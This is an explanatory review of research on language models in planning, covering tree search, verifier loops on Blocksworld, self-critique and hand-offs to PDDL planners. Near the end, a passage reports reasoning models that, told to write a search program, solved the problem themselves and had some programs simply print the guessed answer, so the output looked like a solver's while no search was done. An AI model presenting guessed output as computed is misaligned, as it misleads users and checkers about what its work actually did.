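Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that a larger search can make the answers worse. They used Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. Each simulation moves down from the root of the tree, favouring steps that have scored well so far or have rarely been tried. When it reaches an unexplored position, the model suggests new steps, a critic scores them, and the search updates the average score of every position along the path. After many simulations, the search tends to choose the step it has visited most often.

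The model was Llama2-7B, an old and small open model, which Ugadiarov and colleagues fine-tuned on Game of 24 solutions. The critic was a second network, which they trained on sampled attempts marked right or wrong. They then varied the search budget and compared the standard method with their own version, ReSCALE:

| Tokens used | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
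| 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Best-of-N, with the same critic choosing among 32 complete attempts, reached 54.1% using about 2,500 tokens. Both forms of tree search were therefore far better than independent sampling, including at the largest budget.

The small drop from 84.3% to 82.9% would be weak evidence by itself, because results at each of those budgets varied by about one point depending on the search settings. The drop was clearer on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where the score fell from 56.7% to 53.6%. That removed almost all of the tree's advantage over best-of-N, which scored 53.4%.

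Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that the program had spent most of its simulations on a few steps. The program visits a step more often if it scores well early, and in the end it tends to choose steps with many visits, so running more simulations can reinforce an early mistake.

ReSCALE changes how the program divides its simulations among the possible next steps. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it tries each candidate once and drops the worst four. It then runs two simulations on each of the remaining four, drops two more, and runs four simulations on each of the last two. This prevents any candidate from using most of the simulations before the others have been fairly tested. The model and critic stayed the same, so the way the standard search divided its simulations must have caused at least part of the decline.

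An unreliable critic can also make a larger search do worse. Suppose a critic wrongly approves one bad candidate in ten, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it approves at least one is 34% with four bad candidates and over 99% with 49. The larger search is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the critic rates just as highly.

### Who does the planning in the Game of 24

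The five jobs fall to different parties in the three systems:

| Job | Tree of Thoughts | Search written into the prompt | AlphaZero-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | Researchers | Researchers, who also write example searches | Researchers, who also train the model and critic |
| Proposing steps | Model | Model | Fine-tuned model |
| Judging them | Model | Model | Trained critic |
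| Remembering what was tried | Program | Model, in its own text | Program |
| Choosing what to try next | Program, using the model's labels | Model | Program, using scores and visit counts |

Sharon describes the model in a tree search as a "stateless component" that the search program calls for a suggestion or a score. In Tree of Thoughts, the program keeps a short list of candidates and sorts it by the model's labels, so it has no plan of its own either.

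Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, objects that the tree is only a way to generate varied prompts tailored to one problem. On this view, people have already done the important work by deciding that a step is one equation, writing the examples and choosing the questions. The model just answers enough of those questions for a correct solution to turn up.

Good evidence supports part of this. Yao and colleagues designed different steps, prompts and search rules for each of their main tasks, and had to rewrite the proposal prompt to make GPT-3.5 work. With a generic prompt on two standard benchmarks, the tree improved on a chain of thought by only four points and one point, although GPT-4 already scored above 80% on both. They also report no run with random proposals. In the example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, nine random first equations would include at least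 one of the seven good ones about 89% of the time, so a random proposer with an accurate critic might have done well.

Variety alone doesn't seem to produce the tree's results. A hundred chains of thought reached only 49%, even with a perfect check on the answers, though they all came from the same prompt and so may not have been very varied. But replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the proposer cut the score from 74% to 31%, with the same search program and critic. The model's suggestions clearly mattered, and so did its judgements, since the program used nothing else to decide which branches to keep.

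This reply defends the model's contribution, but not the use of a tree for this kind of puzzle. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) point out that such methods are usually inefficient and neither sound (every answer returned is correct) nor complete (the search finds an answer if there is one). They have the model write the rules of the problem as code, which a person helps correct, and then use an ordinary search program to find the solution. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues try to remove the need for that person. The enumeration method in *PEA* solved all 100 puzzles in a test set with every model tested, while o1 solved 60 of them.

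## Language models paired with plan verifiers on Blocksworld

Tree of Thoughts relies on the model to judge half-finished solutions, which it often does poorly. A simpler wrapper asks the model for a complete plan, runs it through a verifier, sends back any error and asks again. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) builds a general design for planning systems around this loop. GPT-4 solved about a third of small Blocksworld tasks alone and probably close to nine in ten with a verifier. Kambhampati's group concludes that the model only guesses and the verifier makes the answers correct. The experiments support this, but also show that the loop achieves little when the guesses are bad.

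### Checking a plan step by step

Blocksworld has a table, a few blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| Put down A | The hand holds A | A is on the table |
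| Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B |
| Unstack A from B | A is on B and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is clear |

Planning researchers write such rules in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal notation for planning tasks. A domain file lists each action, the conditions it requires (its preconditions), and the changes it makes. A problem file gives the starting arrangement and the goal.

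A verifier reads both files and simulates the plan. The verifier in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that every line is a valid action, that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and that the goal holds at the end. Most of the experiments below used a verifier called VAL. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), VAL also reports the first step that fails and which of its preconditions were unmet.

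Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, give an example with a single tower of four blocks. From top to bottom, they are yellow, red, orange and blue. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan began by unstacking red from orange, and VAL reported that red was not clear, because yellow was on top of it. GPT-4 corrected this in its second plan but made a new mistake:

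| Step | Action | VAL's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Unstack yellow from red; put it down | Allowed |
| 3–4 | Unstack red from orange; put it down | Allowed |
| 5–6 | Unstack orange from blue; stack it on red | Allowed |
| 7 | Pick up red | Fails: red is not clear |

The wrapper added this error to the prompt and asked for another plan. A correct plan puts yellow, red and orange on the table, then stacks yellow on blue and red on yellow, which takes ten steps in all. GPT-4's fourth, fifth and sixth plans all failed at step 9, where it tried to pick up yellow after putting another block on top of it. In two of those plans, that block was red. Stacking red on yellow achieves half the goal, but yellow then can't be moved onto blue until red is removed. Conflicts like this can make a short Blocksworld plan harder to find than a much longer plan that repeats a simple pattern.

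### The LLM-Modulo framework

Kambhampati and colleagues extend this loop to tasks that need several kinds of check, which they call critics. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the actions are possible or the plan stays within a budget. VAL can serve as a hard critic for tasks written in PDDL. Soft critics assess style or the user's preferences, and may be language models. Once a plan passes every hard critic, the system returns it.

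When a critic rejects a plan, it can report only that the plan is wrong, describe one or all of the errors, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan. A controller combines the critics' responses into the next prompt and can change the prompt to get a different kind of plan. The model also translates the plan into the different formats the critics may need.

People help describe each new domain and clarify each new problem, but they don't take part in the loop between the model and the verifier. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explains this choice with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. Someone who knows the answer and keeps asking the model to try again may also be steering it unintentionally. An automatic verifier avoids this problem, although its error messages can still contain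 useful information.

### GPT-4 alone and with VAL

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34.3%). Asking it to track the state after each action raised the total only to 214. By comparison, 39 of 50 human participants (78%) found a valid plan for a task drawn from the same set.

The researchers then disguised the tasks by changing the names but not the rules. "Pick up" became "attack", for instance, and "unstack" became "feast". Such changes don't affect conventional planners, but GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 tasks (4.3%) with an example and one without. When the names were random strings, it solved 12 of 600 with an example, so the misleading meanings of the new words can't fully explain the failures.

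Kambhampati takes this as evidence that language models do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing plans from patterns in their training data instead of working them out. GPT-4 clearly relied on familiar words, but tracking the state raised its score on the disguised tasks from 26 to 54, which suggests that it could do some step-by-step work without those words. The researchers had no human results for the disguised tasks, so it is unclear how much the new names would hinder a person.

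Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a system taking constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. That argument applies to a single forward pass, not to a model call with a chain of thought. They reply that asking for a chain of thought changes the original prompt, which affects how much credit the model should get. Their 2024 results varied widely between models. Without an example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the ordinary tasks and Gemini Pro solved 0.5%. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the disguised tasks.

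Valmeekam and colleagues tested the verifier loop on 50 Blocksworld tasks and 50 Logistics tasks that GPT-4 had failed, allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback from the verifier, VAL. Logistics tasks involve moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them.

| Task | Solved alone | Failed tasks later solved | Average rounds when successful | Estimated total with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
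| Blocksworld | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.68 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 3.31 | 74% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 | 14% |

The last column assumes that the 50 failures were typical. For Blocksworld, the calculation is 34.3% + 65.7% × 0.82, or about 88%. The LLM-Modulo paper reports that Blocksworld performance improved to 82%, but this figure is the share of initially failed tasks that the loop later solved, so it understates the combined result. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, ran the whole loop on 100 new tasks and also got 88%.

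### How much repeated guessing can achieve

If a model finds a correct plan with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a verifier that accepts every correct plan and rejects every incorrect one, as VAL does, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

GPT-4 averaged about 12% across all these task types. At that rate, at least one of 15 tries succeeds about 85% of the time. On the disguised tasks without an example, GPT-4 scored 1/600. At that rate, 15 tries produce a success only about 2.5% of the time, and reaching a 50% chance would take about 416 tries. A verifier can therefore make an unreliable planner useful, but only if the planner is right reasonably often.

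When a model rarely produces right plans, a critic that accepts even a small share of wrong ones can approve more wrong plans than right ones. Suppose the critic accepts every right plan and 5% of wrong ones, and the probability *p* that a generated plan is right is 0.01. Out of 10,000 plans, the critic would accept all 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 100 of the 595 accepted plans, or about 17%, would be right. If *p* were 0.4, about 93% of the accepted plans would be right.

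More tries don't fix this. Suppose the system attempts 100 tasks with *p* = 0.01 and stops at the first approved plan or after 15 tries. It returns about 60 plans with the critic, of which only 10 are right. With a sound verifier, it returns about 14 plans, all of them right, and reports failure on the other tasks.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared these arrangements on 100 tasks of each of four types, including the Game of 24 and graph colouring (colouring the nodes of a graph so that no two linked nodes share a colour). GPT-4 either answered once, checked its own answers in a loop, or worked with a sound verifier that reported the first error. In another arrangement, they gave GPT-4 the original prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, until a sound verifier accepted an answer.

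The last column shows what the formula predicts for 15 independent tries, treating the one-answer score as *p* for every task.

| Task | One answer | Own critic | Verifier with feedback | 15 fresh tries with verifier | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 54% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | over 99% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 46% |

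Self-critique did worse than a sound verifier on every type of task, and worse than a single answer on all but ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers in graph colouring and 100 of 103 correct plans on the disguised tasks, so the loop usually discarded a correct answer and kept trying.

On ordinary Blocksworld, the model accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones (15%). These rates are uncertain because the counts imply an overall accuracy of 82.4%, while the paper reports 71.8%. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 had wrongly approved 38 of the 45 incorrect plans (84%) left at the end of its self-critique loop. This isn't its approval rate for all wrong plans. The loop stops when the critic approves a plan, so most wrong plans left at the end will be ones it approved. Of the 92 plans GPT-4 approved in that experiment,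 54 (59%) were correct.

### Why tries are not independent

The formula greatly overestimates the value of fresh tries, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 40% on the first try and still 40% after 15. Stechly and colleagues found a milder version of this on Blocksworld, where going from 15 to 25 tries raised GPT-4's score only from 68% to 72%. GPT-4 probably had little chance of solving most of the remaining tasks, even with many more tries.

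Repeated tries also need some randomness. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so asking again rarely helps.

When the prompt includes earlier failures, each new plan depends on the previous ones. This can help the model avoid a mistake or lead it to repeat one, as GPT-4 did with the yellow block. Including the failures helped overall on Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of tasks in 15 rounds with specific feedback, compared with 68% in 15 fresh tries.

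### Later models judge their own plans better

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from self-critique, using models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro received 16 solved examples and had up to ten rounds to revise its plan. It solved 49.8% of Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks on its first try and 85.5% after checking its own work. Taking a majority vote among five checks raised the score to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% Gemini reached with the plan verifier VAL. With self-critique, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

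The instructions to the critic contributed much of the gain. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check that they held and write out the new state, which is essentially what VAL does. In an ablation on tasks with three to seven blocks, the model improved from about 56% to 79.5% with these instructions and the domain rules. The final score fell to 74.4% without the domain rules, and to 64.0% without either the rules or the numbered procedure. With only a general chain-of-thought prompt, the score was 57.5%, barely above the starting score.

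The GPT-4 experiments in 2023 gave the critic the domain rules but no such procedure, so some of the apparent progress since then may come from better prompts. The model matters too, because the same method didn't help the smaller Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld.

Self-critique was also less useful on harder tasks. On Blocksworld tasks with up to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 79.5% with its own critic and 92.7% with VAL. On a hard set of navigation tasks, its own critic raised its score from 39.7% to 43.5%, while VAL raised it to 52.3%. The model's most common error as a critic was still to approve a wrong plan. Such errors do the most damage when correct plans are rare.

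These models are now old, and newer ones need less help on Blocksworld, as the title of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) suggests.

### What the model and the verifier each contribute

Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the correctness of the plans to the verifier. This is hard to dispute, because any plan that VAL accepts works under the rules in the domain file, whatever produced it. They also accept that the system can find only solutions that the model proposes. The range of tasks it can solve therefore depends on the model.

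GPT-4 recovered from 41 of 50 failures on the ordinary tasks but only 5 of 50 on the disguised ones. The loop was the same and VAL works equally well with either set of names, so the difference can't come from the verifier.

GPT-4's proposals in this loop were clearly far better than random ones. In the four-block example, only one ten-step plan reaches the goal. A program that chose each action at random from the legal ones would produce that plan about once in 20,736 attempts, so fifteen tries would give it a chance of about 1 in 1,400. These odds leave out longer random plans, which would also sometimes succeed.

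Valmeekam and colleagues tested this more directly with LPG, a conventional planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. On Blocksworld, LPG averaged 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. GPT-4's plans also helped in Logistics, but on the disguised tasks they were slightly worse starting points than an empty plan.

Even so, the model is not a good choice for Blocksworld. Four blocks and a hand have only 125 possible arrangements, so a simple search that remembers the arrangements it has visited could solve the example almost instantly, using only the rules that VAL already has. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient where one applies. They see their framework as mainly useful for problems that such planners can't easily represent.

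The verifier can also help the model by identifying errors in its plans. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the detail of the feedback matters little. Their results support this for three of the four types of task, but on ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of tasks when told only that a plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error. VAL's error messages therefore helped by showing GPT-4 where to look, though the model still had to find the repair. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports a similar limit in a study of replanning, where specific feedback from outside occasionally rescued a nearly correct plan but didn't reliably produce planning ability.

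The person who writes the prompt can contribute more than either the model or the verifier. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on 50 Blocksworld tasks. The model solved 30% at first and 68% after four rounds of error correction. With a strategy the researchers had written by hand, it solved 98% on the first try. Any Blocksworld task can be solved by putting every block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. With a method like this in the prompt, the model has little left to plan, as in the twenty-parcel delivery example.

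### Who writes the verifier

VAL is a general program, but someone has to describe each new domain for it. It only checks that a plan works according to that description. If the domain file for a delivery task leaves out the van's capacity, VAL will accept plans that overload the van.

In the LLM-Modulo design, the model drafts the domain description and a human expert corrects it. They do this once per domain, so the work is spread over many tasks. The model can also help write the critics. When Kambhampati and colleagues applied the framework to a travel-planning benchmark with requirements such as staying within a budget and visiting a variety of attractions, the model suggested which critics to include, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for several. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best earlier methods had produced acceptable plans for only 0.7% of requests. They report about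 six times the baseline performance within ten rounds, which would be about 4% of requests if the baseline is that 0.7%.

Newer models are better at translating plans into a form that a program can check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans and their requirements into a formal model, and a conventional program then tested whether the requirements held. The system judged plans correctly 95.9% of the time with GPT-5 and about 52% of the time with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the test without fully capturing the original plan's intent, so even a sound checker can't guarantee that the system judges the original plan correctly.

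Some tasks have no complete description to check a plan against. A simulator can sometimes replace the verifier, but someone has to write that too. Space missions use a looser arrangement, in which several people and programs each check the part of a plan they understand and raise objections. Kambhampati and colleagues regard this as closer to most real planning than a single proof of correctness. For something like an essay, opinion may be the only check available. Kambhampati points out that this makes a language model's criticism look better than it is, because its mistakes are hard to prove.

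A person can do the final check but can also make mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 48 participants GPT-4's suggested plan for a Blocksworld task and compared them with 49 who had no help. The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, time taken or mental effort. Three participants accepted a wrong suggestion as correct, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

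## Classical planners as tools, and frontier models planning without them

Unlike a verifier, which only checks plans, a classical planner can find them. It is a conventional search program that reads the same PDDL files and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, without using a language model. If a model only has to translate a request into PDDL, the planner can do all the searching, and the model's own planning ability hardly matters. This hand-off raised one OpenAI model's average score from 28% to nearly 100% on a standard set of tests. But some recent models do about as well on their own. On 360 new and mostly much harder tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more without tools than any of the three planners in the comparison.

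### From a request to a PDDL file

Suppose someone asks for twenty parcels to go by van from a depot to a customer's house. The domain file has to describe each action. Loading might look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?x) (at ?v ?x))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (at ?p ?x))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with specific parcels, vans and places. The precondition requires the parcel and the van to be in the same place. The effect puts the parcel in the van and removes it from that place. The problem file lists the parcels, the van and the two places, starts the parcels and the van at the depot, and sets the goal of having every parcel at the house.

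Most planners avoid visiting all seven billion situations in this small world by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many actions remain. One common heuristic is calculated as if actions never undid anything, so a van that has driven to the house still counts as being at the depot too. Even with this simplification, the delivery takes 41 actions. Loading a parcel lowers the estimate to 40, while driving off empty leaves it at 41, so the planner keeps loading. A search that always continues from the situation with the lowest estimate reaches the goal in 41 steps, with 21 possible actions at each, so it examines at most 861 new situations.

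The planner put all the loading before the driving without being instructed to. The model (or a person) set up the problem, and the planner did the other four jobs.

The planner exposes some translation mistakes but not others. If the model omits the road between the depot and the house, no plan exists and the planner reports a failure. But the planner reports no error if the model specifies the wrong house, because it can still find a valid plan for delivering there.

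### GPT-5.4 with and without a planner

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated the whole hand-off in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. A model turns the request into a structured list of goals and constraints, then into PDDL, and a planner such as Fast Downward tries to solve it. A validator reports any errors, and the model uses the report to choose a specialised repair prompt, such as one for fixing syntax or one for finding forgotten constraints. It can also write a new prompt for the problem. After at most four rounds, another model call translates the plan back into English.

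A 2026 version of the work includes results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench, a test suite from Kambhampati's group:

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

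The planner seems to have helped GPT-5.4 greatly and Gemini not at all, but GPT-5.4's unaided scores are suspiciously low. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks without the wrapper. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how much reasoning they allowed each model. GPT-5.4 can run with its reasoning switched off, and it most likely ran that way here, or close to it. If so, most of the 70-point gap reflects a missing chain of thought, and the model might have closed much of it by writing out its working.

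The results for two weaker models are probably a better guide to what the planner adds. GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.7% to 89.7%. On a task where robots paint floor tiles in a pattern, GPT-5-mini rose from 26.0% to 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10.5% to 53.8%.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because GPT-5-mini graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates without the wrapper varied by 6.8 points on average, and by 12 on one task.

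The planner didn't help the stronger models with scheduling. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% alone on arranging meetings around a city and 81.3% with the planner. On planning trips between cities, it scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 98% either way. GPT-5.4's low trip scores may be due to misreading the task more than to poor planning. The answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. A planner can't correct this kind of misreading because it works from the model's description of the problem.

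Translation doesn't require a large model. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, to write problem files for Fast Downward. On disguised Blocksworld, which was not in the training data, the model and planner together succeeded on 87.3% of tasks. Working alone, GLM-5 succeeded on 82.0%, Claude 4.6 on 60.5% and GPT-5.2 on 6.2%.

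Before fine-tuning, about 76% of the small model's files on a broader test were valid PDDL, but the planner found a plan for only about one in ten of those. Fine-tuning raised that share to 80%, and sending the planner's error messages back to the model added less than a percentage point. Any plan for the model's own file counts as a success here, even if the file describes the wrong task. But the planner's results also matched those for the correct file about 81% of the time, so files describing the wrong task were probably uncommon.

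### Models that write part of the search program

A model can also contribute code to the search itself. In Thought of Search, Katz and colleagues have the model write two short functions. One lists every situation that a single action can lead to, and the other checks whether the goal has been reached. For the Game of 24, the first function would take 4, 9, 10 and 13 and return up to 36 sets of three numbers. An ordinary search program then calls the functions as often as it needs to. Once the code is right, solving more puzzles takes no further model calls.

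Blind search works for a game with a few thousand sequences, but it would be impractical for the twenty-parcel delivery, which has seven billion possible situations. Larger problems need a good heuristic, and the general-purpose ones miss some constraints. If the van has room for only one parcel, the delivery takes 79 actions, because the van makes 20 trips out and 19 back. The heuristic that ignores how actions undo earlier facts still gives an estimate of 41, because it treats the van as empty even after loading. Someone who understood deliveries could easily write a function that counts the return trips.

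In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write several candidate heuristics in Python for each domain. A program tried them on practice tasks, and the best one guided a conventional search on new tasks. Searches using the chosen heuristics solved many more unseen tasks than those using standard general-purpose heuristics.

The model does part of the judging here, but only once per domain and in advance. A bad heuristic can slow the search or stop it from finishing in time, but it can't make the search return an invalid plan, because the search still applies the domain's rules at every step. The model's mistakes are therefore much less harmful than in Tree of Thoughts, where a wrong label could permanently remove the right answer.

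La Malfa and colleagues also mention work by Silver and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write Python programs that produce plans for a whole domain. If such a program contains a general method, such as putting every block on the table before building, planning may require no search.

### Translation as problems grow

Adding a block to a Blocksworld task adds only a few lines to its PDDL file, but it multiplies the number of possible situations. As problems grow, a model's accuracy should therefore fall much less when it translates them into PDDL than when it plans the solution itself. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, using English descriptions of Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks.

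When the three models planned directly, their success rates all fell to 20% or lower by 30 blocks. When they only had to write the problem file, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model without a reasoning mode, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but dropped to 30% at 100. It often added facts to the starting arrangement or left out parts of the goal. When a wrapper gave it one sentence at a time and joined the resulting lines, it got every 100-block file right. So Qwen could translate each sentence, but it made mistakes when it had to translate hundreds of facts at once.

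A correct file doesn't guarantee a plan, because the planner still has to search for one and can run out of time. This happened on the larger tasks, so the researchers counted a file as a success if it exactly matched a correct one. All the tasks have solutions, but someone using this system on 100 blocks might have ended up without a plan.

Real requests can also be much shorter than the problems they describe. One sentence can say that the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 are in a single stack, but the PDDL for this runs to tens of thousands of lines. The same researchers wrote 270 tasks of this kind, with up to 100 objects of the main type, and asked the models for a Python program that would print the PDDL file. With this method, the strongest models made no errors. On the harder tasks in two domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and nearly four times as many reasoning tokens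 when it wrote the file directly. Direct translation still worked for 80% to 90% of tasks about making sandwiches for 300 children, but the models couldn't complete the files for 1,000.

A model can also mistranslate a very simple problem. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used Sokoban puzzles with a single box in a straight corridor 5 to 100 squares long. The player starts at one end and pushes the box to the other, so the solution is the same move repeated. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B could each use up to 32,768 tokens, but their accuracy dropped sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

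The corridor requires no search, but the model has to know how long it is. The map is a row of nearly identical characters, and the models miscounted them. A model with a 3% chance of losing count at each square would get through 25 squares about 47% of the time and 100 squares about 5% of the time. In many failed runs, the model also repeated the same move or thought until it ran out of tokens.

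Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a correct domain file and access to planners, so that it only had to describe the map in PDDL. This improved its accuracy only modestly. Invalid PDDL caused just seven failures in 320 runs. More often, the model got the length of a corridor wrong, and the planner solved that incorrect map.

Monti and colleagues suggest that the 25-move limit may reflect the architecture of these models. La Malfa and colleagues later reran the longest corridors (90 to 100 squares) with other models, and their results make this unlikely. Without the planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 76%. With it, these scores fell to 20% and 68%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from about 13% to 34%. The wrapper therefore hurt models that could already do the task, perhaps because translating the map added a step at which they could get the corridor's length wrong.

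### Solving the problem while translating it

A reasoning model might work out the answer in its chain of thought before it writes the PDDL, even though the hand-off is supposed to leave the search to the planner. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models on scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. The models had been told to write a program or formal description and let it find the solution.

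The models did some of the solving themselves in 85% of the chains of thought, by trying values or ruling them out. This solving took up 24% of all their reasoning tokens. In 77% of the chains, the solving passages contained a complete answer.

Most of that came from scheduling and logic puzzles, where the output was usually a Python program or a set of constraints. When the models translated Blocksworld into PDDL, only 51% of the chains of thought contained any solving, and solving made up about 4% of the text. Amonkar and colleagues gave the models a correct problem file as a reference for this task, which may have reduced the solving. Even so, the planner did nearly all of the planning in Blocksworld, the case closest to the hand-off described above.

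Solving the problem in the chain of thought was also mostly redundant. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, only 163 (9%) used anything from the answer reached there, and the rest computed it afresh. Forty-seven programs just printed the answer, 40 of them from one model on one scheduling task. The output of such a program looks like that of a reliable solver but is only as good as the model's guess. When the guess was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 that did their own search were. When the guess was right, the printed answers all passed, so checking the output couldn't reveal that the program hadn't searched.

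Amonkar and colleagues also stopped most of this in two scheduling tasks by replacing the names, times and distances with placeholders. The program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97% without lowering accuracy, which may have risen slightly. On these tasks, the models could describe a problem well without solving it. Hiding the values also shows that the models didn't do the searching, since a model can't work out a schedule from times it has never seen.

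### Models against planners on 360 tasks

The best evidence on what models can do without this help comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld and Sokoban, the domains included running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks.

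Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan. The three planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
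| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's failures on tasks with five blocks were good evidence about that model, but we can infer very little from them about these newer models. The score rose from 20 with GPT-4.1 to 205 with GPT-5, the next step in OpenAI's numbering. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp attribute the increase to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

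Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best planner, with one attempt at each, so I would call it a draw if the results had been similar across domains.

Gemini solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, while the best planner scores in those domains were 38 and 31. On the rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and the LAMA planner solved 34. Overall, Gemini matched the best single planner, but using the best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini.

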